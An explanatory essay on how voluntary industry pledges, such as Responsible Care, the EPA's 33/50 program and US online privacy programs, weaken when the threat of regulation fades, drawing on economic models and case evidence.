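# How voluntary industry pledges weaken when the threat of regulation fades

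## What voluntary pledges are and how to tell whether they have weakened

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry to do something that the law does not require. Chemical makers have pledged to pollute less, food companies to advertise less to children, website operators to protect visitors' data, and AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Firms make many of these promises while lawmakers or regulators are weighing a binding rule. Often the firms hope to do enough voluntarily to forestall the rule.

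Governments may accept such promises when there is too little political will to pass a law. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, counted more than 50 voluntary environmental programs at the US federal level, all begun since 1991. Some covered problems, such as climate change, where this was the case.

### Four kinds of arrangement

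The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, sorts voluntary approaches to environmental protection into unilateral commitments by industry, public voluntary schemes and negotiated agreements. It helps to split unilateral commitments in two, because a promise by one company raises different problems from a promise by a whole industry. That gives four kinds:

- A single firm's promise: McDonald's replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging.
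- An industry code run by a trade association: the US chemical makers' association started Responsible Care, a code on safety and pollution, in 1989.
- A program run by a government agency: in 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, which invited firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals.
- An agreement negotiated between industry and government: in 1995 German industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signaled that it would hold off on an energy tax.

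Members of an industry code share a reputation, so blame for a broken pledge is harder to assign than when a single firm breaks its own. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) cites the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, after which the shares of other chemical companies also fell. Because one firm's accident can hurt the others, each firm's restraint helps protect the whole industry. Each firm therefore has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from other firms' restraint while doing little itself.

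Agency programs mostly offer rewards, such as public recognition and technical advice. According to Brouhle and colleagues, the US programs are typically non-binding, and a firm that misses its goal can lose at most its membership. In a negotiated agreement, the government usually makes a concession that it can, in principle, withdraw. Courts can enforce some of these agreements. Delmas and Terlaak note in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (2002) that the Dutch agreements, which are tied to pollution permits, have the status of civil contracts.

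The boundaries between these kinds are not firm. Delmas and Terlaak treat the German climate pledge as a deal in place of a tax. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a Resources magazine article summarizing a book of case studies, instead describes the 1995 declaration as industry's own, made without any threat of regulation. In its account, government pressure came later and led to stricter goals. The disagreement matters because a pledge made without any threat is not evidence of what happens when a threat fades.

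### When a regulatory threat recedes

A regulatory threat is the possibility that government will impose a binding rule if firms do not act. Its strength depends on how likely firms think the rule is and how much they expect it to cost them. An unlikely rule may be as strong a threat as a likely one if it would cost firms far more. The threat fades when firms start to think the rule is less likely or expect a milder one.

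The threat of regulation can fade in several ways. A bill may die in the legislature, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. An agency may exempt an industry from a rule, which removes the threat for that industry but not for others. A legislature may take away an agency's power to act, which is the hardest change to undo because restoring the power usually takes another law. Or a new government may change course. It is hardest to tell when this last change happened, because officials may stop working on a rule without a vote or an order.

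Some threats of regulation were weak from the start. Delmas and Terlaak argue that where several bodies share power over policy, a regulator may lack the backing to carry out a threat, so firms can discount it. Brouhle and colleagues see US agencies in this position because Congress limits their role in lawmaking. The end of a bill or a change of government is therefore a useful marker only if firms took the threat seriously beforehand.

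Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* lists two motives for voluntary action besides regulatory pressure: saving money, and satisfying customers, investors or workers. A company that cut its energy use to save money has no reason to stop when proposed legislation fails. We should therefore expect some pledges to outlast the threat of regulation that accompanied them, and some do.

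### Five routes by which a pledge can weaken

A pledge weakens most visibly when members leave or the program closes. Leaving is easy because joining was optional, and Lenox points out that a firm facing punishment under an industry code can escape it by resigning. A program's name can disappear while its work continues, however. Around 2000, the EPA renamed Climate Wise, a program on industrial greenhouse gases, and moved it under another program, Energy Star.

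Dilution means rewriting a pledge so that it requires less. A target may drop, a deadline may slip, or a firm commitment may become an aspiration. Some programs allow for this from the start. For example, Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative, a program for large polluters, let each plant set its own goal and revise it later as long as it told the state (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton 2016, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*). Anyone who has the earlier text can spot dilution by comparing the two versions. Some revisions have made pledges stricter.

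Breaches may also go unpunished, so that a firm loses nothing by ignoring the pledge even though its membership and wording stay the same. Many pledges are unenforced from the start. By Lenox's account, Responsible Care had no history of expelling members over its first decade. Unpunished breaches are therefore a sign of weakening only where somebody once enforced the terms.

Symbolic participation is joining a program without changing conduct. Unlike a free rider, who can benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining, a symbolic participant also gets the program's certificate. A drop in reporting may be an early sign of it. All 53 plants that joined Tox-Minus reported on their first full year, but only 42 reported on the second. A missing report does not prove that a plant had stopped trying, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence to judge by.

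The last route is displacement, in which a firm moves the restrained activity somewhere the pledge does not cover, such as another country, product or category of waste. The firm can then keep its pledge to the letter while the harm continues elsewhere. Harrison describes a concern that plants were relabeling waste streams so that they no longer had to report them.

### Why conduct is hard to measure

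Exit and dilution leave written records, but symbolic participation and displacement show up only in firms' conduct, and information about that is often missing. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring and 47 required no monitoring at all. A pledge without these requirements can remain in place for years while firms' conduct gets worse without outsiders knowing.

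The main US exception is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register in which industrial plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster in 1984 and a serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia in 1985. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, the list now has 799 individual chemicals and 33 chemical categories. A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals that amount is 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways. More than 20,000 plants file each year, and the data go back to 1987.

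Researchers value the TRI because the duty to report does not depend on any pledge. Members and non-members both file, and they keep filing after a program closes. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) sets out the register's limits. The TRI does not require anyone to cut releases. Most of the figures are plants' own annual estimates. The EPA has added industries and chemicals and changed thresholds over the years, so a trend means little unless the reporting rules stayed the same throughout. Harrison adds that a plant can appear to pollute less by changing how it estimates its releases.

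Pounds are also a crude measure of harm. Harrison reports that the total weight of on-site releases recorded in Canada's similar register fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, but the same releases rose by 9% when weighted by toxicity.

Even accurate figures do not show what a pledge achieved, partly because they can include cuts made before it began. ARET, a Canadian program launched in 1994, let each plant choose its own base year, as far back as 1988. By the end of 1998 members had reported a cut of 67%, but roughly half of it predated the program.

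Conduct may also improve for reasons unrelated to a pledge, such as a recession, a new technology or a separate law. Among plants that reported to the Canadian register in every year from 1993 to 1998, on-site releases fell by 37%. Harrison then excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new national regulation, and one Quebec plant targeted by enforcement action. Releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7%.

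Firms that join a voluntary program differ from firms that do not. Researchers call this self-selection, and Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* names it as a major difficulty in evaluating any such program. It can bias results in either direction. Firms that were going to clean up anyway may join to get credit, which makes the program look better than it is. Dirty firms may also join for cover, as Lenox found with Responsible Care, which makes the members look bad even if the code did some good.

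### Comparing members with non-members

The usual remedy is a comparison group of firms outside the pledge that are as similar to the members as possible. Researchers use these firms' record to estimate what the members would have done without the pledge. They often build the group by matching. They estimate how likely each firm was to join, based on earlier characteristics such as size and industry, and then pair each member with a non-member that was about equally likely to join.

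Difference-in-differences compares the change among members with the change among non-members:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Subtracting each group's starting level removes any fixed gap between them, and subtracting the non-members' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the pledge began, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

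The Ohio program shows the arithmetic. Griffiths and colleagues used TRI figures on air releases from before and after the program's start in 2007. The averages per plant, in pounds, were:

| Group | 2003 | 2012 | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 members | 1,006,044 | 311,980 | −694,064 | −69% |
| All 264 non-members | 272,164 | 100,440 | −171,724 | −63% |
| 48 matched non-members | 801,059 | 351,697 | −449,362 | −56% |

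Members cut their releases by 522,340 pounds per plant more than all non-members did, but by only 244,702 pounds more than the matched plants did. In percentage terms, the gap is wider with the matched plants, at 13 points, than with all non-members, at 6. The result can therefore depend heavily on the comparison group and the units. Releases also vary so widely from plant to plant that a few big polluters can swing an average.

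Griffiths and colleagues also found something that matters for any study of regulatory threats. The state had invited 100 of its largest polluters to join, and the invited plants cut their releases by significantly more pounds than the others whether or not they joined. Firms may have reasoned, the economists suggest, that Ohio would turn to mandatory cuts if the voluntary program failed. (Invited plants were also the biggest, so an equal percentage cut would look larger in pounds, and in the unmatched comparisons the effect was not statistically significant in proportional terms.)

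If the threat of regulation changes how both members and non-members of a pledge behave, comparing the two groups will miss much of the threat's effect. When the threat fades, both groups may slacken together, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged. Evaluators also need to check whether conduct across the whole industry got better or worse.

Matching can account only for traits that researchers can observe. To deal with traits they can't observe, such as how much a firm's managers care about safety, researchers can use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more or less likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used regulatory pressure over pollution, reasoning that it pushed chemical firms toward joining Responsible Care but did not directly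 affect accidents at their plants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of firms under such pressure join the code, compared with 40% of other firms, and that the firms under pressure have 2 fewer accidents per 100 plants. If the pressure reduces accidents only through membership, the extra 20 percentage points of membership account for the 2 avoided accidents, so joining prevents about 10 accidents per 100 plants among the firms that joined because of the pressure. But if pressure over pollution also makes managers more careful about safety in general, the estimate of the code's effect would include accidents prevented by their caution. Good instruments are rare, and Griffiths and colleagues did not try to use one for Ohio.

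### Pledges that never worked and pledges that decayed

If a program ends with poor results, the pledge may never have changed anything, or it may have worked for a time and then weakened. Showing that it weakened requires evidence from different points in time.

German cement makers, who were covered by the 1995 climate pledge, appear to belong to the first history. According to Resources, their yearly gains in fuel efficiency under the pledge were about the same as their average over the previous two decades. Climate Wise is closer to the second, because its measurable effects, which were slight and mixed to begin with, vanished after two years. Other programs take time to show results. In the EPA's Strategic Goals Program, according to the research that Griffiths and colleagues review, members did no better than non-members at first but did better in later years, so an evaluator who looked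 only at the early years would have missed the improvement.

To show that a pledge weakened after the threat of regulation faded, researchers need to observe firms' conduct before the pledge, during the threat, and after it faded. Even then, the timing may mislead them, because effort can decline for other reasons. In Denmark, firms received tax rebates in exchange for energy-saving agreements. Most of the savings came in the early years, which left fewer to find later. The rebates were still available as savings slowed, and firms that broke their agreements had to repay them in full.

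## Why firms pledge under threat, and what should happen when it fades

Economists usually model a voluntary pledge as a response to the threat of regulation. The firm would rather do nothing, but it may be able to make a costly law less likely by acting first. These models leave out other reasons for restraint, such as pleasing customers, but they give definite predictions about what firms will do when a law becomes less likely.

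*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents one of the standard models of why firms pledge under threat. A regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary target. If the firm refuses, the legislature imposes a mandate with some fixed probability. In the simplest case, the firm should accept any target that costs no more than the mandate's cost multiplied by that probability. As an invented example, suppose the mandate would cost the firm $10 million. If the firm puts the chance of a mandate at 60%, it should accept a target that costs up to $6 million. If that chance falls to 20%, the limit falls to $2 million.

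The regulator also has reason to settle, since a bill that fails brings no cleanup. In an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The more likely a mandate is, the more cleanup that agreement generally brings. With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have reason to join when the alternative is an emissions tax.

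### Doing just enough to keep opponents out of politics

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, examined where the threat comes from. In their model, somebody has to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the government sets a rule that depends on how hard each side lobbies.

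Because campaigning for a law costs consumers money, firms can head off a campaign by doing less than the law would require. Suppose a law would be worth $100 to consumers and a successful campaign would cost them $30. If firms voluntarily provide cleanup worth $70 to them, consumers have nothing to gain from a campaign. If a campaign would cost more than $100, consumers won't campaign even if firms do nothing. When campaigning is very cheap, preventing it may take so much cleanup that firms prefer to do nothing and fight the law.

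Firms that coordinate can forestall a law in more cases than firms that act separately. A firm acting alone will contribute only if its own effort determines whether a campaign happens.

In a 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues compared US states from 1987 to 1992 to test whether a stronger threat leads to more restraint. They measured the threat by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Their measure of restraint was TRI releases of the 17 chemicals in the EPA's 33/50 program, divided by the output of the seven industries that released most of them. States with more members per resident had lower releases per dollar of output. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents, and one more member per thousand was associated with releases about 5% lower, relative to the average. States with more members also made larger cuts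 over the period.

Pollution may affect how many people join conservation groups, so the economists used an instrumental-variable method. They predicted each state's membership from traits such as education and the Republican share of the 1988 vote, then related the predicted figures to releases. Education is a doubtful instrument because states with more graduates may also attract newer and cleaner plants.

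The data also come from years when the threat was probably growing, because the first TRI figures, released in 1989, had made campaigning cheaper. The test supports the idea that firms pollute less where the threat is greater, but it doesn't show whether they would pollute more again if the threat shrank.

### How much effort a threat produces

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) reduces the argument to a formula. An industry can choose any level of cleanup z at a cost of z², and an advocacy group values that cleanup at z. The net benefit, z − z², is greatest when z is 1/2, so the regulator would propose a mandate of M = 1/2. The group must spend k to campaign for the mandate, which then passes with probability ρ.

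If the industry has already cleaned up to a level V, the bill would add only M − V. The group's expected gain from a campaign is therefore ρ(M − V), and it stays out of politics if this is no more than k. Rearranging gives the smallest voluntary effort that keeps the group out:

V = M − k/ρ

In the model, an industry gains nothing if it does too little to stop the group from campaigning, and doing more than enough costs money without adding protection.

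If a campaign costs 0.1 and the bill has an 80% chance of passing, the industry must make a voluntary effort of 0.5 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.375 to keep the group out. At 40%, the effort needed falls by a third, to 0.25. At 20%, the group would stay out even if the industry did nothing.

The pattern is less orderly when campaigning is cheap. The industry compares the cost of forestalling the bill, V², with the expected cost of doing nothing and facing it, ρM². It acts only if forestalling costs less. With a campaign cost of 0.1, forestalling is always cheaper. With a campaign cost of 0.02, the results are:

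| Chance that the bill passes (ρ) | Effort needed to keep the group out | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of facing the bill | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.479 | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.479 |
| 90% | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.225 | nothing |
| 50% | 0.460 | 0.212 | 0.125 | nothing |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.100 |
| 3% | none | 0 | no campaign | nothing |

When the law has a 50% chance of passing, the industry does nothing, because deterring the group from campaigning would take almost as much cleanup as the law would require. At 5%, the industry chooses a cleanup level of 0.1, even though the law is far less likely, because that small effort is enough to make a campaign not worthwhile for the group. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action may therefore appear early in an issue's life, disappear as a law becomes more likely, and return when the law is almost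 certain.

They offer this to explain why firms make pledges when no law seems close. Their example is the Chicago Climate Exchange, formed by 28 large companies that promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006. The Bush administration opposed mandatory limits at the time.

The surprising result holds only in a narrow range, however. With a campaign cost of 0.02, the small effort is worthwhile only if the chance of the bill is between 4% and about 5.2%. The top of the table may matter more in practice, because a small change in the threat there can make a large difference to conduct. An industry facing a 95% chance of a law does nearly everything the law would require, while one facing a 90% chance does nothing.

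Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this uncertainty for a bill with a 90% chance of passing. When the campaign cost averages 0.17, greater uncertainty about it raises the industry's effort from roughly 0.32 to 0.37, because the industry wants to deter even a group that can campaign cheaply. When the cost averages 0.05, the same uncertainty lowers the effort from roughly 0.45 to 0.39, because the cheapest campaigns become too expensive to prevent and the industry settles for deterring only a group with high costs. A change of government that mainly makes politics harder to predict could therefore strengthen or weaken new pledges.

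### Lasting investments and recurring costs

These figures describe what an industry would choose when it first faces a given threat. But Lyon and Maxwell assume that voluntary effort is a sunk investment, so an industry that has already acted cannot undo it. If an industry installs equipment worth 0.375 when the chance of a law is 80%, it still has that equipment when the chance falls to 40%.

In their 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues note that firms' effort has no strategic effect unless it binds them. An advocacy group has little reason to stay out of politics if firms can drop their restraint as soon as it does. The draft gives three examples of binding effort: building cleaner technology into a plant, selling an environmental group the right to dictate how a forest is logged, and running advertising that permanently ties a firm's image to its restraint.

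Many pledges lack this permanence. The economists do not say so, but their reasoning implies that a firm is likely to keep equipment it has already installed after the threat fades, because removing it would save little. Measures with recurring costs, such as staff, tests and forgone sales, are less likely to last, because the firm saves money as soon as it drops them. A chemical plant that has rebuilt a production line will probably go on polluting less. But a food company that has given up profitable advertising to children can gain by resuming it at any time, and an AI company must pay for safety tests again with each new model.

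The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Equipment wears out, and some of it costs money to run, so a plant may switch off a filter even if it leaves it installed. The effect of a past investment should therefore last only until the firm has to maintain or replace the equipment.

### Signing with no intention to comply

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modeled agreements that a firm can break. The regulator cannot take the firm to court, so its only punishment is to ask the legislature for a law. The firm keeps its promise only if:

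C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here B is the amount of cleanup the firm promised, and C(B) is what that cleanup costs. L is the amount the law would require, so C(L) is the cost of complying. The firm would also spend x(L) on lobbying to soften the law. The discount factor δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and adjusts for the punishment coming later. A lower δ means the firm cares less about future costs.

Suppose the law and the lobbying would together cost the firm 20, and δ is 0.8. The firm then treats the future punishment like a cost of 16 today, so it keeps a promise that costs 10 and breaks one that costs 18.

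The firm will sign the more expensive promise anyway. If it refuses, the regulator asks for the law at once, which costs the firm 20. If it signs and then defaults, the law comes later, and the firm counts the cost as only 16. Glachant calls this a "delaying" strategy. The firm is willing to sign any agreement, however demanding, so its signature is no evidence that it intends to comply.

A regulator that foresees this may achieve more by setting a modest target that the firm will meet than an ambitious one that it will ignore. Lobbying makes the problem worse because a legislature that gives in to it passes a weaker law, which is also a weaker punishment for ignoring the target. Even so, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) found that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future.

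Glachant's model assumes that the law always follows a breach. To study a fading threat, we can extend the condition in a way that the original does not, by multiplying the right side by p, the chance that the government still carries out the punishment:

C(B) ≤ pδ[C(L) + x(L)]

With the same numbers, a firm keeps a promise that costs 10 as long as 16p is at least 10, and defaults once p drops below 0.625. The firm still keeps its promise as p falls from 0.9 to 0.65, so a pledge may look secure until shortly before it fails.

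As p falls, the most costly promises should fail first. A promise that costs 4 survives until p drops below 0.25. Firms also have a reason to dilute their promises. When p is 0.5, the expected punishment is 8, so a firm that would break a promise costing 10 would keep one rewritten to cost 8. p also depends on whether anybody notices the breach, so outside monitoring could slow the decline.

### How a pledge can weaken the threat behind it

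A threat may fade for reasons unrelated to a pledge, such as an election, or because the pledge succeeded. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, modeled a regulator that must win support for a law by gathering evidence and persuading legislators. The firm first cleans up a little on its own, then negotiates an agreement with the regulator, which can turn to the legislature if the talks fail.

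The firm's early cleanup reduces what a law could achieve. The regulator would therefore put less effort into getting one passed, which makes the law less likely and lets the firm hold out for a weaker agreement.

This example uses the costs and benefits from Lyon and Maxwell's model, plus an invented assumption that giving the law a probability p of passing takes the regulator p²/4 in effort. If the firm has done nothing, the law would add a net benefit of 0.25, and the regulator raises p to 0.5. If the firm has already cleaned up to 0.1, the law would add only 0.16, and the regulator raises p only to 0.32. As a result, the most total cleanup the firm would accept in an agreement falls from about 0.35 to 0.29.

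The result depends on what the regulator's work achieves. Fleckinger and Glachant found that if it affects only how strict the law is, not whether it passes, the firm gains nothing by acting before the negotiations. They also found that early action benefits society when the regulator goes straight to the legislature without negotiating. Some cleanup then remains even if the bill fails.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action reduces the demand for regulation. Participants first rated their support for strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about voluntary steps that companies could take, and rated the rules again. The steps could be shallow or deep (packaging with 30% or 70% recycled content) and narrow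 or broad (taken by half or all of the companies).

Relatively modest steps by companies reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry joined. In simulations from Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies took shallow steps, and 4% when all took deep ones. Shallow steps by the whole industry thus lowered the supporters' success rate by 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for deep steps.

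An industry that wants to forestall regulation has reason to favor symbolic participation, recruiting every firm while asking little of them. Low requirements also make recruiting easier, because firms give up less by joining.

The experiments are limited as evidence about fading threats because participants responded to descriptions of what companies could do. In real politics, opponents would point out that a pledge is shallow, and support for regulation might recover if companies broke it.

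Glachant's condition suggests why the effect on support matters. A pledge that persuades lawmakers to drop a bill also lowers p, the chance of the punishment that gave firms a reason to keep the pledge. The threat can return when firms default, because a law would again achieve more and, by Fleckinger and Glachant's reasoning, the regulator should work harder for one. How soon the regulator can act depends on how quickly it learns of the breach and whether it still has the power to regulate.

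### Motives that do not depend on lawmakers

Fleckinger and Glachant separate restraint that is profitable in its own right from restraint that firms undertake for political reasons. In their model, a firm at zero effort has already made every environmental improvement that is profitable in itself. If the threat of regulation disappeared, firms should therefore fall back only to that point.

How far firms' voluntary efforts would fall without a threat of regulation depends on how much restraint is profitable. The 1998 draft by Maxwell and colleagues cites the manufacturer 3M, whose "Pollution Prevention Pays" program had cut emissions by more than a billion pounds since 1975 and saved about $500 million. But it also cites a North American chemical company that earned a 55% return on environmental projects suggested by its employees, and −16% on all its environmental projects combined. A firm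 like this would have reason to keep the employees' projects without any threat, but would probably not have chosen many of the others.

A pledge can also benefit a firm by improving its reputation. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, note that a green reputation can increase demand for a firm's products, and that firms in an agreement can share information and innovations. Restraint may also help a firm attract investors or motivate its staff. The evidence on customers is mixed, however. Malhotra cites findings that they are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. Customers can also reward only what they know about, so a firm can expect more approval for a visible change, such as new packaging, than for an internal safety test.

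Activists can threaten firms directly with boycotts. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled firms that face both regulators and boycotts. They found that firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott even when no regulator is active. A pledge made under such pressure could last after a bill fails, and might become stricter if activists who had lost in the legislature turned to the companies instead.

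Owners and staff may also want restraint for its own sake. Lenox observes that the owners of a privately held firm may be willing to sacrifice returns for the public good. Professional norms could have a similar effect. If engineers see a safety test as part of doing their job properly, a manager who wants to drop it to save money has to overcome their objections. This support depends on who owns the firm and who works there, so a sale or a wave of departures could end it even if the threat of regulation had not changed.

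## Programs that closed or emptied after lawmakers turned away

Testing whether a pledge depends on a regulatory threat requires cases in which the threat ended at a known time, and two US cases come close. Companies that dealt in personal data set up five prominent privacy programs between 1997 and 2000, while the government was considering privacy laws. By 2003, four of the five had closed, become inactive or lost most of their members. Cigarette makers adopted an advertising code in 1964 to prevent federal rules, and in 1965 Congress blocked those rules for four years.

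The history of the privacy programs comes mainly from *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011). Robert Gellman is a privacy consultant, and Pam Dixon directs the World Privacy Forum, the non-profit that published the report. Both are privacy advocates, and they wrote when companies were again offering to regulate themselves. They compare the early programs to a Potemkin village, built to look good from a distance, but much of their evidence comes from archived web pages and government documents, which others can check.

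### How the threat of a privacy law rose and faded

The threat of regulation came mostly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had little power to write privacy rules itself, but it could ask Congress for a law. In June 1998 it published a survey of more than 1,400 commercial websites. In its main sample, 92% of sites collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about how they handled it.

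The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's data, and Congress passed one within four months, which showed firms how quickly it could act. The FTC did not yet ask for a law to protect adults, but it gave Congress a model to consider if industry failed to regulate itself, according to *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, an FTC report to Congress (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999).

More websites disclosed something about their data practices as the threat of regulation grew. In 1998, 71% of the busiest sites did so. In a 1999 industry-commissioned survey of the top 100 sites, the figure was 93%. But only 22% of those sites addressed all four principles the FTC cared about: notice, choice, access and security. In 2000 the FTC concluded that self-regulation had fallen well short and recommended a general online privacy law.

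Congress did not pass one. Gellman and Dixon say the pressure had eased by 2002 or 2003, but they do not tie the change to a particular vote or decision. At times they seem to infer it from the programs' decline. For example, after describing how one group went quiet, they write that the threat behind it had "apparently" disappeared. This reasoning is circular if it is used to show that the fading threat caused the decline. The privacy case therefore gives only a rough date for the end of the threat.

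### What happened to the five programs

| Program | Began | What it promised | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Limits on supplying non-public personal data, with yearly reviews | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Members would post privacy policies | Little sign of activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | Privacy policies, with monitoring and a complaints service | Took no new applications after 2007 |
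| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | A way to opt out of targeted advertising, with audits | Fell from 12 members to 2, then revived in 2007 and 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Privacy education and model practices | Handed over its work in mid-2002 |

The Individual Reference Services Group represented companies that sold information for identifying or locating people. Its 14 members included Equifax, Experian and Lexis-Nexis. They promised to restrict who could obtain non-public information and to publish a summary of a yearly compliance review. Some members carried out reviews, but the group did not put the reports on its website.

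The threat of regulation eased early for this group. In a 1997 report, the FTC advised Congress to give the group a chance to show that its principles worked. (Gellman and Dixon's text dates this advice to 1999, but their endnotes give 1997.) The group still lasted almost four more years, perhaps because the reprieve came with conditions. The FTC was still unhappy that people could not check their own records for errors, and the group had agreed to revisit the issue in 18 months.

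When the group closed, its lawyer said that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a law on financial privacy, now regulated the information its members sold. The World Privacy Forum report calls this explanation deceptive because the law had passed almost two years before the group closed and applied to financial institutions, which the report says the members were not. The report also cites accounts from the time that members no longer felt threatened and did not want to keep paying for an expensive organization.

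This rebuttal isn't conclusive, because the lawyer was talking about the information, not the companies. A law that limits what banks may pass on can affect a data seller that isn't a bank. If the law did restrict some of the members' business, then the threat of regulation hadn't simply faded, since a binding rule had partly replaced the pledge.

The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, soon after the FTC asked for a general privacy law. Its backers included IBM, Ford and AT&T. In 2001 it announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect their privacy with technology. In mid-2002 it transferred its activities to other groups, and by 2008 its old web address hosted an unrelated page about lung disease. Its closure is weak evidence of how companies handled data, because its work was mostly education and its members had promised few specific limits.

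Members of the Online Privacy Alliance agreed to post a policy explaining what information they collected, how they used it, whether they shared it and what choices visitors had. By 1999 the Alliance had more than 80 companies and trade associations, but Landesberg and Mazzarella note that it did not monitor members or punish breaches. The Alliance's own most recent news on its website dates from November 2001. In 2011 the site listed about 30 members, including a company that no longer existed.

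Some of the alliance's work outlasted it. TRUSTe, a program that let websites display a privacy seal, had incorporated the alliance's guidelines into its license agreement in 1998. Websites also had no need to take down their posted privacy policies when the alliance became inactive. Like the installed equipment in Lyon and Maxwell's model, a posted policy costs little to keep. But honoring it can mean giving up revenue from data every year, and Gellman and Dixon did not measure whether the alliance's members kept honoring their policies.

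BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau system, had the most demanding program. Applicants completed a compliance questionnaire, accepted monitoring and joined a complaints service that published statistics on its cases. By 2000 it had licensed more than 450 sites belonging to 244 companies, a tiny share of the web. The World Privacy Forum report suggests the strict requirements put companies off.

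The timing of BBBOnLine's closure fits the theory poorly. The program continued for about five years after the pressure eased and stopped taking applications in 2007, when the FTC was becoming interested in online privacy again. Gellman and Dixon think a lack of support probably ended it, but they don't know the specific reasons. In 2011 some companies were still citing the defunct program in their privacy policies.

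### The advertising program that revived

The Network Advertising Initiative, a program for companies that tracked people across websites to target advertising, weakened in several ways. Members offered an "opt-out cookie", a small file on a person's computer that recorded a choice not to receive targeted ads. The FTC supported the drafting of the program's standards and voted on its creation.

The program's 12 founding members were only a fraction of the industry, and most were soon gone. Membership fell to a low of two, which Gellman and Dixon place in 2002 in one passage and 2003 in another. The program then weakened its pledge by creating a class of associate members, who did not have to comply fully with its standards. Membership rose, and by 2006 associates outnumbered full members.

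The program had delegated enforcement to TRUSTe, which was itself a member for a year. TRUSTe also published less about complaints over time, and in 2006 it stopped reporting on them separately. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone ever carried out the required audits, so this part of the pledge may never have worked.

Meanwhile, the standards went out of date. Deleting cookies could also delete a person's opt-out. Companies could switch to newer tracking methods that the standards did not cover, although Gellman and Dixon don't show how far members did so.

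The threat of regulation returned in 2007. The FTC scheduled a public meeting on behavioral advertising, and several companies joined the program or announced that they would. In 2008, after FTC staff had proposed principles for the industry, the program published new draft standards and invited public comment for 45 days, which it had never done for the original version. Membership grew, and the program eventually abolished the associate category.

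A revival like this is stronger evidence than a decline. Programs can lose members because their founders move on, money runs short or the issue stops being new, but these causes would not normally bring members back just as a regulator returned. Publicity from the World Privacy Forum's harsh 2007 review of the program can't have prompted the companies to join, because the review already mentioned that they were joining. It may have influenced the new standards the following year.

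The revival shows that companies responded to the FTC, but not that the new standards changed how they treated people's data. Gellman and Dixon decline to judge the revived program and argue that a fair evaluation must wait until the pressure fades again.

### Other explanations for the privacy programs' decline

The programs weakened during the dot-com crash, the collapse in internet companies' share prices that began in 2000. Some of the advertising program's missing members may have failed or merged rather than quit. Gellman and Dixon do not report how many companies remained in the industry in 2002, so we cannot tell whether the program's membership shrank faster than the industry did.

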